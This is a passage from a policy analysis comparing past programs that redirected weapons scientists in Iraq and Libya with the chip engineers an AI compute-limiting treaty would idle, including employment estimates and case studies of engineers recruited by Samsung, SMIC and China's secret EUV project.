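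The coalition was meanwhile arresting some of the people it wanted to employ. Its wanted list had more than 300 names, and it had detained 105 of those people by March 2005. It published only the top 55 names, so most scientists could not find out whether they were on the list, and many hid. The Iraq Survey Group acknowledged that some of the arrests were mistakes. A specialist who fears arrest has good reason to avoid an employment office run by the governments making the arrests, even if the jobs pay well.

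Several sources report that Iran approached Iraqi scientists. Dehgan said that scientists told him this. He also said that he often heard Farsi in Baghdad's restaurants, but that is weak evidence. A 2004 US government review, *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*, cites reports that Iran and possibly other countries had approached Iraqi weapons and missile scientists. The review did not publish the intelligence behind this claim.

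There is much less evidence that Iran succeeded. In March 2005 the Iraq Survey Group knew of "only very limited reporting" that hostile states were recruiting these scientists, and had no reports that any had joined a program to build weapons of mass destruction. It mentioned an allegation that members of an Iraqi Shia party had smuggled a rocket scientist into Iran for Iranian intelligence. This may have been the missile chief whose flight the press reported in 2003.

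Kay and Scott Ritter, also a former inspector, doubted that the scientists posed much of a threat, because Iraq's technology was outdated and worse than its neighbors'. The scientists' skills had also had 12 years to fade. But the Iraq Survey Group warned that even one or two of the scientists could matter, and the director of a missile program could plausibly be one of them.

The team knew of only one scientist from the pre-1991 programs who had helped terrorists or insurgents, but it had several reports of other Iraqis with general chemical or biological training doing so. One network had set up laboratories around Baghdad to make chemical weapons. Even a complete list of former weapons scientists would have left out nearly all of these people. That gap was tolerable if the main worry was a state seeking rare expertise, but serious if the main worry was crude weapons.

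### Libya kept paying its scientists

In March 2003, Libya's intelligence chief reportedly approached British intelligence and offered to give up the country's nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. After months of secret talks, British and American intelligence officers visited in October and December to interview Libyan scientists and were reportedly struck by their openness, according to SIPRI's *Libya’s renunciation of nuclear, biological*. Unlike Dehgan, the officers had a functioning government to introduce them to the scientists.

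The 2004 review called Libya's scientists "similarly vulnerable" to foreign offers. But Libya's government told the Americans that it would keep paying its former weapons scientists and engineers, about 200 of whom the Energy Department considered a proliferation risk. The department therefore concentrated on converting weapons facilities. It helped scientists at Tajura, formerly Libya's nuclear research center, move into desalination and the chemical analysis of water. It planned to finish by 2009.

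By May 2007 the department had spent about $934,000 on five Libyan projects. GAO found that about $910,000 of this, or 97 percent, had gone to the department's own laboratories in the United States, and that $24,000 had been spent in Libya, equivalent to $120 for each of the 200 scientists.

In every country except Libya, the department limited its laboratories to 35 percent of the funds, the limit Congress had set after the earlier complaints about IPP. As worded, the law applies that limit to the whole program's yearly funds, so a small project in Libya did not necessarily break it. The department told GAO that it would continue in the same way and would ask Congress to remove "any perceived ambiguities."

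Spending nearly all the money in American laboratories was more defensible than it looks, because Libya was already paying the specialists' salaries and may have needed American expertise more than cash. A grant to a Libyan chemist would partly have replaced money his government was willing to spend. But it also meant that no one could tell from the budget or the number of projects whether anyone in Libya had changed jobs.

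The Energy Department began work in Iraq and Libya without explicit authority from Congress to take its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP) beyond the former Soviet Union. The Defense Department asked for such authority before expanding its own work, and Congress let it spend $50 million of unused threat reduction money outside the region, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Globalizing Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2004).

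### What delay and consent changed

| Case | When pay began | Host's consent | Were staff known by name? | Other jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Sixteen laid-off scientists reportedly had no severance a year later | The government closed its own program | Yes, to their employer | Some transfers, but the employer cut most of its staff |
| Iraq | First hires in the first half of 2004 | An occupation authority ruled; an Iraqi ministry cooperated | Only from padded or incomplete lists | Few, and universities were dangerous |
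| Libya | The government said it would keep paying | Yes | About 200 by estimate; foreign officials had met some | The state kept them on and converted facilities |

Iraq's program hired its first scientists 10 to 15 months after the invasion, which was faster than the ISTC, which took 25 months to open, but too late for anyone who left in 2003. Too few departures were reported to establish that faster pay would have kept people at home, and a missile director with reason to fear arrest might have fled anyway. But the risk was greatest in the first months, when the scientists had lost their salaries and nobody had yet offered them anything else. The simplest remedy is to keep paying people through their existing employer from the day the forbidden work stops, as Libya offered to do, and to look for new jobs afterwards. Treaty parties could arrange this before they close any programs.

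Leaving weapons scientists on their own government's payroll works only if that government intends to comply. Libya's consent gave foreign officials access to its scientists and saved donors the cost of their salaries, but the scientists still worked for the government that had employed them to build weapons. Saddam had used the same arrangement to keep his experts. Libya's arrangement was safer because the government also opened its program to foreign officials and let them help convert its facilities, so a return to weapons work would have been harder to hide.

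In Iraq the donors could recruit scientists without a hostile government's consent, which the ISTC could never do. But they had no cooperative government to provide help such as personnel records, working banks and police protection, and each scientist had to decide alone whether the job was worth the danger.

The Arms Control Association's *Securing WMD Expertise* notes that people had discussed redirection programs for Iran and North Korea since at least 2004, and it names Syria among the places where an opportunity might arise. After Syria's years of civil war, donors would probably have the same trouble finding specialists and keeping them safe there as they had in Iraq. In Iran, donors would need the consent of a government that had reportedly tried to hire Iraq's scientists, and they would have to ask it for more than a promise to keep paying its own scientists.

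## Which chip workers a compute treaty would idle

A compute-limiting treaty could leave most chip workers in their jobs, whereas weapons specialists in South Africa, Iraq and Libya lost their old work when their programs ended completely, even where the state kept paying them. Governments that agreed to stop training more powerful AI might still want chips to run the AI they already had, and some of the processes used for AI chips also make chips for phones. How many people lost their work would depend on what the treaty prohibited.

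### What the draft agreement permits

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training any AI with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. People could keep using existing AI services.

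Article VI allows plants to keep making AI chips if inspectors can follow each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to a declared data center. A plant that inspectors can't monitor must stop making AI chips until they can. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, may also limit how many AI chips the parties make each year. The limit is meant to allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion," while preventing a party from building spare capacity it could use after leaving the treaty.

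In their notes, Scher and colleagues discuss banning all new AI chips if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. They prefer to let production continue because the chips have valuable permitted uses. A ban would still need inspectors to confirm that each plant had closed or was making only other kinds of chips.

Article VIII restricts research, including work on better ways to fabricate AI-relevant chips and on faster or more efficient AI chip designs. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which would make a secret data center easier to hide. New manufacturing methods might let someone make chips outside the few plants that inspectors watch. A technical body would decide which restricted research could continue under monitoring and which had to stop. Many chip designers wouldn't know whether they still had a job until officials had classified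 their work.

### The ISTC as a precedent

Article IX suggests ways to check that the parties obey the research restrictions. Officials could interview researchers, put auditors in high-risk organizations and monitor the employment of people who work, or used to work, in or near restricted fields. A version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would also have officials monitor these people's whereabouts.

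Scher and colleagues cite the ISTC as a precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. They say it also shows how incentives, alongside penalties, could discourage prohibited research by experts who "may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement."

The ISTC is a better precedent for the incentives than for the monitoring, since it didn't track what scientists did outside its own projects. The scientists had accepted its checks in return for money. Under Article IX, officials could monitor researchers who received nothing. An engineer who had lost a job because of the treaty would have little reason to help those officials. The draft has no article that creates jobs for such people or sets out who would pay for the jobs.

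Scher and colleagues estimate that about a million people work for the most relevant hardware companies. They say governments could monitor semiconductor engineers at extra cost, but that monitoring the companies might be cheaper. They argue that a small rogue group would struggle to build a fab because chipmaking depends on so many specialized suppliers.

*The Closing Window* (2026) notes that new semiconductor manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) goes further and argues that nobody could build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today, though this could become feasible if dangerous AI came to need much less computing power. This is a good argument against worrying about engineers who set out on their own, but a state with an older fab and a large budget is in a different position. Monitoring a company also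 reveals little about people who have left it, so inspectors would lose track of an engineer who loses a job there just when they would most want to know about the next employer.

Other proposals do no more for chip workers. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposed agreements into categories. Two of the proposals, the MIRI draft and the "pause button" plan in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), include caps on chip production. Two, the MIRI draft and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), provide for monitoring researchers' employment. None of the categories covers jobs, pay or retraining. But the comparison deals only with technical enforcement, so it might have left out a jobs program even if a proposal included one.

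*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban, including monitoring chip-design software and chip fabrication, but none is a jobs program. The MIRI Technical Governance Team comes closest, writing in a post on the forum LessWrong that the coalition would fund places in safer research for former AI developers, which would also make them more expensive for rogue states to hire. The same reasoning could apply to chip engineers, but the post doesn't mention them.

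### The people who make an AI chip

Making an AI chip takes several kinds of specialist, who often work for different companies:

- Chip design. Engineers at companies such as Nvidia decide how the chip will work and lay out its circuits. They use specialized software from Synopsys, Cadence or Siemens, and a design kit from the fab that will make the chip.
- Process development. Engineers at the fab work out the long series of steps and machine settings for each new generation of chips, known as a process node. They try to make the features smaller without producing too many defective chips.
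- Production. Engineers and technicians run the line day to day, check the silicon wafers and correct the settings when results drift.
- Equipment service. Engineers from toolmakers such as ASML install the machines, repair them and keep them accurate.
- Memory. Other fabs make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data to the processor very quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it.
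- Packaging. Specialists join the processor and the HBM in a single package. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most advanced AI chips, also dominates this step.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a running chip plant needs service engineers, spare parts and continual adjustment of its processes. A covert fab could not ask ASML to repair a machine without risking exposure, so a former service engineer might be as useful to it as a more senior scientist.

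### Which jobs would stop

Governments could limit chip production in several ways, each of which would affect different workers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to check that a fab makes only approved designs or no more than a set number of chips, as well as shutdowns that others could verify from satellite images and electricity use.

Monitored production would idle the fewest people. Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips, but its staff could return once monitoring was in place. Engineers who install new machines might be out of work for longer. Article VI requires the whole executive council to agree to any sale of AI chipmaking equipment between parties, so either the United States or China could block one. The draft doesn't restrict parties from selling each other equipment for other advanced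 chips. However, an EUV lithography machine can print both phone chips and AI chips, and the annex that is supposed to give the full definition of AI chipmaking equipment hasn't been written.

Companies might also cut jobs because they sold fewer chips. AI developers that could no longer do the largest training runs would need fewer chips for training, though they might use some of the freed chips to serve customers instead. Suppliers' sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty would mostly end.

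An annual cap would mainly affect production, memory and packaging. A cap that allowed only replacements could be much stricter than it sounds, because most AI chips are new. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If this stock has doubled every year and each chip lasts four years, about 10.8 million of the chips are less than a year old and only 1.3 million are due for replacement within a year.

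Companies could therefore make 1.3 million replacements in the first year of the cap, 2.7 million in the second, 5.4 million in the third and 10.8 million in the fourth. Output would fall by almost 90 percent and return to its old level three years later, so a company that dismissed its engineers in the first year would want to rehire them by the fourth.

A steady cap of about 5 million chips a year would avoid most of this disruption. It would allow the same total over four years and cut output by just over half from the start. But for the first two years companies would make more chips than wore out, so the world's stock would grow to about 26 million before shrinking. Governments would have to decide whether keeping engineers in steady work was worth temporarily having almost a third more AI chips.

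A research ban would mainly affect chip designers and process developers, while production staff could keep making existing chips. Who is affected depends on the wording. The 2025 draft restricts only research that would "materially advance" progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification. The web version of *Article VIII* has no such limit and restricts any advance in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components." Phone chips and AI chips can use the same process, so a strict official could stop an engineer who works only on phone chips from improving it.

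A full halt would end all work on AI chips, including design, because nobody could manufacture the new designs. Many production workers might keep their jobs if their plants switched to other chips.

Companies' decisions would also depend on how long they expected the limits to last. The MIRI draft has no end date, and the halt could last for decades. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied a treaty that caps the computing power used to train an AI, and recommended a fixed period after which a new organization would set the conditions for raising the cap. A company that expected the cap to rise in five years might keep its best engineers by giving them other work. It would be more likely to let them go if the ban were indefinite. Finke warns that AI developers who expected an agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. A chip company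 that had kept its team could do the same.

### An estimate of how many people

Scher and colleagues reached their figure of about a million by adding up the employees of ten companies, which came to 896,000. Samsung and Huawei account for 471,000 of these, but many of their employees make phones and other products. The other eight companies employ 425,000 people. The counts date from 2023 to 2025. Intel's count of 125,000 is the largest of the eight and one of the oldest, so large layoffs or hiring there since 2023 would change the total noticeably.

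The 425,000 include accountants, sales staff and many engineers who never work on AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the core technical staff are probably a small subset of their total, and that only a few thousand researchers may be crucial. The headcounts don't show how many people work on AI chips, so estimating that number requires assumptions. The following table assumes that 70 percent of employees in each group are technical staff, such as engineers and technicians.

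| Companies | Employees | Assumed share working on AI chips | Technical staff working on AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Intel and SMIC (mainly fabs) | 229,000 | 5–15% | 8,000–24,000 |
| SK Hynix and Micron (memory) | 90,000 | 10–30% | 6,300–18,900 |
| Nvidia and AMD (design) | 62,000 | 40–70% | 17,400–30,400 |
| ASML (equipment) | 44,000 | 10–30% | 3,100–9,200 |
| All eight | 425,000 | 12–28% | about 35,000–83,000 |

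The assumed share is low for the fab companies because most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support, and because Intel and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC employ 145,000 of the 229,000 people at these companies. The share is high for the design companies because Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. All these shares could be wrong, and halving them would halve the totals.

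Each kind of treaty would idle a different part of this group.

| Treaty variant | Assumed share of technical staff idled | People idled |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored production | 0–10% of those working on AI chips | 0–8,000 |
| Annual cap | 25–50% of fab, memory and equipment staff working on AI chips | 4,000–26,000 |
| Narrow research ban | 50–90% of AI chip designers, plus the 15–25% of other AI chip staff who develop processes | 11,000–40,000 |
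| Broad research ban | The same share of designers, plus process developers for every kind of chip | 47,000–91,000 |
| Full halt to AI chips | Everyone working on AI chips | 35,000–83,000 |

A cap that halved output would probably idle less than half the staff, since a fab's machines need maintenance even when it makes fewer chips. The range for the cap therefore starts at 25 percent and leaves out designers, though some would probably lose their jobs as sales fell. For the research bans, the highest assumption is that 90 percent of designers would stop work. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier AI research by 90 to 99 percent, but he calls this speculative, and chip designers might respond differently.

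By these figures, a broad research ban could idle more people than a complete halt to AI chip production. The MIRI draft allows production to continue, yet its research restrictions could put tens of thousands of specialists out of work, or almost none if officials let most chip research continue under monitoring. Governments could therefore save more jobs by defining "AI-relevant" narrowly than by arguing over the size of an annual cap. But a narrow definition would leave companies free to improve manufacturing processes for phone chips, which could later be used to make better AI chips.

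The estimates are too low because they leave out Samsung, which makes HBM, and Huawei, which designs AI chips. If 5 percent of their combined 471,000 employees worked on AI chips and 70 percent of those were technical staff, a full halt would idle about 16,000 more people. Scher and colleagues had no count for Google's AI chip design division. They also left out several suppliers that appear in PauseAI's *building the pause button*, including the optics maker Zeiss, the packaging company ASE and Japanese makers of photoresist, a chemical used to form the patterns on a chip.

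The range for a full halt is close to the estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior Soviet weapons scientists. But the chip figure includes junior staff and technicians, whom the Soviet figure excludes, so similar sizes don't mean the two groups would be equally dangerous.

### How many could make other chips

Many idled specialists could look for work on chips for phones, cars, industrial machines or ordinary computer memory. The MIRI draft doesn't restrict trade in these chips between parties, and it allows a plant to switch to making them.

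Production engineers and equipment service staff would have the easiest time moving to other chip work, because a plant that switched from AI chips to phone chips could keep many of the same machines. Memory engineers could move from HBM to ordinary memory, though specialists in stacking the chips might find fewer openings. Engineers from the most advanced fabs could probably work on car and industrial chips, but they would use only part of their skill because those chips often use older processes. Designers of AI chips could design other processors, but Nvidia and AMD would need to find new products for them to work on or let them go. Advanced packaging specialists might have the most trouble, because their work is closely tied to AI chips.

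Vacancies would also limit how many people could move. By the same estimates, the eight companies have between 215,000 and 263,000 technical jobs on other chips. If they had openings equal to 5 percent of that number, there would be room for about 11,000 to 13,000 people. That would be enough for everyone idled by a cap at the low end of the range, but for only about 40 percent of them at the high end. After a full halt, it would be enough for 13 to 38 percent. If the same number of jobs opened every year, placing everyone after a halt would take nearly three years in the best case and nearly eight in the worst. Other chipmakers would hire some people too, so the wait could be shorter.

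These workers may be in demand. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes an industry of more than 300 companies in Taiwan that needs a reliable supply of specialized workers. But this doesn't show how many jobs would be open after a treaty. When AI chips are selling well, companies compete for engineers and build new fabs, and both can make workers seem scarce. If a treaty then cut AI chip production, some of those openings would disappear just as more people were looking for work. A government that relied on a shortage measured before the treaty could badly overestimate how many specialists would find jobs without help.

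Moving people to other chips could also keep together the team that a state would need for a breakout. Article VI allows officials to stop monitoring a plant once it has properly switched to other work, but also requires them to monitor any plant that could "potentially" make AI chips, which might include a fab making phone chips on an advanced process. If officials treated the switch as final, the same engineers could keep working together on the same machines without inspectors.

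## Where chip engineers have gone when they left or lost their jobs

An engineer who lost AI chip work under a treaty and couldn't find work on other chips might get an offer from a rival company or a secret project. Chip engineers have left to join or start rival companies since the 1950s, and journalists, courts and economists have examined some of the later moves closely. But few of the best-known engineers who moved had lost their jobs, so their careers are an imperfect guide to what people do after a layoff.

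### Japanese engineers in South Korea and China

When South Korean companies were learning to make chips, they hired skilled engineers from Japan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Repeated Semiconductor Technology Leaks... Growing Concerns Over Following Japan's Footsteps*. The share of good chips that a fab produces depends on how its engineers arrange and run the machines, and they learn much of this on the factory floor. One Japanese engineer who joined Samsung in the 1980s still works in South Korea as a chip consultant.

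Japanese know-how did not spread through Korean companies by itself. *A study on the Role of Japanese Engineers in Korean Industrial Innovation* describes firms where staff changed jobs often and sometimes left no manuals, so colleagues gained little from what one engineer had learned in Japan. Japanese advice was also worth much more to a company with the factories and staff to use it. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Im Hyung-kyu, Former Samsung Electronics President*, Im recalls that when Samsung became the largest memory chip maker, its technology was no better than Japan's and it won by making more chips. By his account, it overtook Japan in technology by the late 1990s, when it had twice as many engineers as its competitors, though he may underrate the Japanese advisers Samsung hired.

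Between 1998 and 2002, the Japanese chipmakers Fujitsu, Toshiba and Mitsubishi gave up commodity memory chips, and Hitachi and NEC merged their memory businesses. Samsung was already ahead in memory chips by then, so hiring engineers who lost their jobs in these cutbacks can't explain how it took the lead.

An undated article reposted by Industry Analysts describes three Japanese electronics engineers whom foreign companies tried to recruit. None of them made chips, but two of the stories show how losing a job can change an engineer's mind about working for one. A specialist in laser copying at Ricoh had turned Samsung down for about ten years, and agreed to an interview only after his boss pressed him to resign. He then refused the job because it involved long trips abroad and he had elderly parents to care for. Another man, in his 50s, lost his job in a restructuring and went to work for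 a Chinese manufacturer, analyzing Japanese smartphones in its office near Tokyo, so a count of emigrants would have missed him. The third, Takahisa Mizuta, joined Samsung in 2000 because it gave him money and freedom to pursue an idea that had made little headway at Hitachi.

Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy used patents to trace people who left Japanese electrical machinery makers between 1976 and 2015. Tech Wire Asia reports that 490 went to South Korean companies, 196 to China and 350 to other Asian rivals. Together, that is about 26 people a year from an industry much larger than chipmaking. But the count includes only people who file patents, so it leaves out most technicians and production engineers, whom a new fab might need more than inventors.

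Fujiwara (2014), in *IP System and Corporate R&D Activities*, found that Japanese engineers who left for other Asian companies tended to be more competent than those who stayed, and to have held positions where information accumulated. But *The effect of employing knowledge workers from technologically advanced countries* (2017) concluded that successful companies needed people who could analyze and solve problems, rather than "star inventors." That study matched inventors' names on about 270,000 Japanese patents with names on Chinese, South Korean and Taiwanese ones. It checked that the technical fields were similar, but could still mistake two people with the same name for one. Fujiwara (2016) found that the Japanese recruits raised the number and quality of their new employers' patents, though their contribution was "limited."

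Most of these companies had to tempt good engineers away from other jobs. A treaty could put many such engineers out of work at once, with fewer legitimate employers competing to hire them.

### Liang Mong-song at TSMC, Samsung and SMIC

Liang Mong-song joined TSMC in 1992 and became one of its leading research engineers. *The Liang Mong-song Story* (Chen 2015) reports that he earned NT$626.9 million, about $20 million, in his 17 years there. In 2006, the company passed him over for a vice president's post and assigned him to a program for getting more value out of older technologies. He later testified that this left him feeling "cheated, insulted and completely unappreciated."

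An engineer at TSMC resigned in 2009. The company held half of his bonus shares, which he would lose if he worked for a competitor within two years. Six months after resigning, he was teaching at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, which belongs to the Samsung group. TSMC suspected that he was already working for Samsung, but he denied it, and the company paid him more than NT$100 million (about $3 million) for the shares. In July 2011, two months after the last installment, he became chief technology officer of Samsung's logic chip division. Five former TSMC colleagues went to Samsung with him.

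TSMC sued him. Travel records showed that he had spent 340 of 630 days in South Korea while teaching one three-hour class a week. TSMC's Korean lawyers discovered that he was also teaching at Samsung's corporate university, inside a factory complex, and that his ten students there were experienced Samsung employees. TSMC also submitted an analysis of several generations of chips, which found that Samsung's older chips resembled those of IBM, the supplier of its original technology, while the later ones looked more and more like TSMC's. The likeness suggests that he passed on TSMC's technology, but the analysis came from TSMC, and engineers can also copy part of a rival's chip by studying it under a microscope.

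The first court ordered Liang not to reveal TSMC's trade secrets or information about its research staff, but let him stay at Samsung because his noncompete agreement had expired in February 2011. In May 2014 an appeal court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of 2015, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in August 2015. According to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015), a law firm's summary of the case, no Taiwanese court had previously barred an executive from working for a competitor after a noncompete expired. Accounts differ on whether the courts found that he had leaked anything. The South China Morning Post reports that the Supreme Court found he had given Samsung trade secrets, while Chen describes the appeal ruling as a precaution against a leak.

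In December 2014, Samsung began mass-producing chips with FinFETs, a more efficient kind of transistor that Liang had worked on at TSMC. TSMC expected to start at least six months later. For the first time in more than a decade, an Asian competitor had overtaken TSMC in logic chips.

In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Three years later he threatened to resign, angry that the board had brought in his former boss without consulting him. In his letter, as translated in Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*, he claimed to have completed five generations of technology, from 28 nanometers to the more advanced 7, in about three years. He said an average company would need more than ten. The claim was self-interested, but SMIC was shipping 7-nanometer chips by 2022.

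### One leader, many engineers and imported machines

Liang could not simply have taken TSMC's 7-nanometer process to SMIC, because he left TSMC in 2009 and its 7-nanometer chips reached Apple's phones only in 2018. He did know how to lead a large team from one generation of chips to the next, and other people at SMIC may have known more recent methods. According to Verdict, SMIC had employed engineers from TSMC since its founding in 2000. Hundreds of Taiwanese chip specialists have moved to the mainland. In his own letter, Liang credited more than 2,000 engineers.

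SMIC also depended on foreign machines. It had no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, so it used older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposed the same layer several times to print finer patterns. TSMC had already shown that this worked, as The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Traitor, From Samsung's Mercenary to China's Semiconductor Hero* explains. China imported $2.5 billion worth of ASML's DUV equipment in the first seven months of 2023. SMIC's newer N+3 process still relies on machines bought before 2022 and some Chinese tools, according to Tom's Hardware.

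That process also shows how far skilled people can get with older equipment. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, found that N+3 has the same transistor density as TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7-nanometer process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found that it remains well behind the 5-nanometer processes at TSMC and Samsung. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), the same firm judged that N+3 would not be viable for data center AI chips, because these are much larger than phone chips and too many would come out defective. A company might give up at that point, but a government that badly wanted AI chips might pay for the waste.

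The career of Chiang Shang-yi, the former boss whose return had angered Liang, shows that an expert's new venture can fail for lack of money. Chiang, who had been TSMC's chief technology officer, left SMIC in 2019 to help set up Hongxin, a multibillion-dollar chip startup in Wuhan. He resigned within a year as the company ran out of cash before producing anything, according to Caixin's *Clash of Two Tech Whizzes Reflects Leading Chipmaker SMIC at Crossroads* (2020).

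Liang probably saved both Samsung and SMIC a lot of time. But both gave him large teams and well-equipped fabs, so his career doesn't show how much he could have done for a small, poorly equipped covert fab.

### The secret EUV project in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a project much closer to a covert program. Two people with knowledge of it said that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen completed a prototype EUV lithography machine in early 2025. The team included former ASML engineers, who reverse-engineered their old employer's machines. The two people said this would have been nearly impossible without the engineers' close knowledge of the technology. ASML says it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

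The recruits included recently retired, Chinese-born engineers and scientists, who had sensitive knowledge but fewer professional ties to hold them back. Recruiters also approached people who were still working. Two Chinese nationals employed by ASML in the Netherlands said that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company that coordinates much of the effort, had been contacting them since at least 2020.

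In 2019 China began a national drive to bring home chip experts working abroad. Signing bonuses started at 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000), and recruits could also get money towards a home. Reuters took these amounts from government policy documents, so they don't show what each person in Shenzhen received. Even the lowest bonus was about 50 times the $8,300 that the ISTC had committed per participant by 1998. One recruit was Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, whose team at a Shanghai research institute filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Two other people told Reuters that China gave some recruits with foreign citizenship Chinese passports and let them keep their other nationality, although it officially prohibits dual nationality.

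One engineer was surprised to get an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. Inside the compound, he recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using false names. Nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building, or even that they were there. Huawei employees on chip teams elsewhere often slept at work and could not go home during the week. Those with more sensitive tasks had limited use of their phones. Huawei also kept the teams apart, so that few people knew how large the effort was.

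Reuters gives no number for the ASML veterans. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera filmed each graduate's desk, and those who successfully reassembled a component got a bonus. The project could train new people as well as use the veterans' skills, and the recordings may preserve some skills that are hard to write down. Huawei's network of companies and research institutes across the country involved thousands of engineers.

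The prototype could generate extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. It filled almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus. Its builders had trouble obtaining optics as precise as those Zeiss makes for ASML. They took parts from older ASML machines, bought others secondhand, and used restricted components from Japan's Nikon and Canon. Intermediary companies sometimes hid who the final buyer was. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

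The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML had a working prototype in 2001 but did not produce its first commercially available chips until 2019. The Chinese team can study a finished machine, which ASML could not. Making a few working chips is also much easier than building a machine that a fab can run all day.

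ASML told Reuters that it made sense for companies to want its technology, but that copying it was "no small feat." It said it guarded its trade secrets and let only selected employees see information about EUV, but could not control where former employees worked. Huawei and the Chinese authorities did not respond to requests for comment.

### What later reports added

Some technology journalists thought the first reports made too much of the machine. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, calls it a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts and points out that ASML's suppliers and research partners hold much of the necessary skill. Reuters' sources had said that the light source worked, which conflicts with Jacobs's account, but both accounts agree that the prototype had made no chips. This had apparently not changed by August 2026, when James (2026), in *Chinese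 chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, described a prototype that had made none.

In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made and would be ready for sale in three to five years. The source produced 15 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production machines need about 250 watts or more. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that China might be publicizing prototypes partly to persuade the United States to lift its export controls. His explanation fits a startup promoting a product better than it fits a laboratory where people work under false names.

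China has made more progress with DUV machines. In July 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began mass-producing immersion machines, with plans for about five that year and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. The company had taken in teams from two earlier Chinese developers. Immersion machines print finer patterns than other DUV machines. ASML makes about 130 of them a year, and its models are much better. But SMIC has shown that a fab can get to 7 nanometers with DUV, so a covert fab might not have to wait for EUV.

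The Shenzhen project began with recruitment in 2019 and had still produced no chips seven years later, despite bonuses, thousands of engineers and a government's full support. Other states would probably have years to discover a similar project. They would have less time if the state running it already had a fab and only wanted to hide part of its output.

### Whether the recruits were out of work

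Retired engineers seem to have given recruiters a better opportunity than unemployed ones. South Korean prosecutors say a former Samsung employee copied out details of Samsung's process by hand and then recruited engineers for ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's biggest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers. He looked for people who had run into problems at Samsung, or retired experts who had taken up teaching, according to VnExpress' *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*. In August 2026, TechSpot reported on a former Samsung engineer named Jeon, who had joined CXMT in about 2016 after almost three decades at Samsung. He told a court in Seoul that CXMT had lacked basic laboratories and at first had no plans to do its own research.

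| Engineers | Situation before the offer | What seems to have mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Ricoh copying specialist | Forced to resign | Samsung still valued his skills, but he refused for family reasons |
| Takahisa Mizuta | Left Hitachi for a Japanese startup, then joined Samsung | Freedom to pursue his own project |
| Liang Mong-song, to Samsung | Resigned after missing a promotion | Status and more advanced work |
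| CXMT's targets | Unhappy at Samsung, or retired and teaching | Not known in most cases |
| ASML veterans in Shenzhen | Some recently retired | Large bonuses, perhaps also career or loyalty |

Liang had earned an average of about $1.2 million a year at TSMC, so he can't have left because he needed money. The Shenzhen recruits' motives are harder to judge. Their Chinese origins could suggest loyalty to China, but recruiters may have picked them because they spoke the language and had family there. The engineer who was surprised to be given a false name may have accepted the job without knowing how secret the project was.

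An employment program open only to people who had lost their jobs would have missed most of these engineers. Many more of them acted out of ambition or resentment than out of desperation. Layoffs can still do harm, since the Ricoh specialist listened to Samsung only after he had lost his job.

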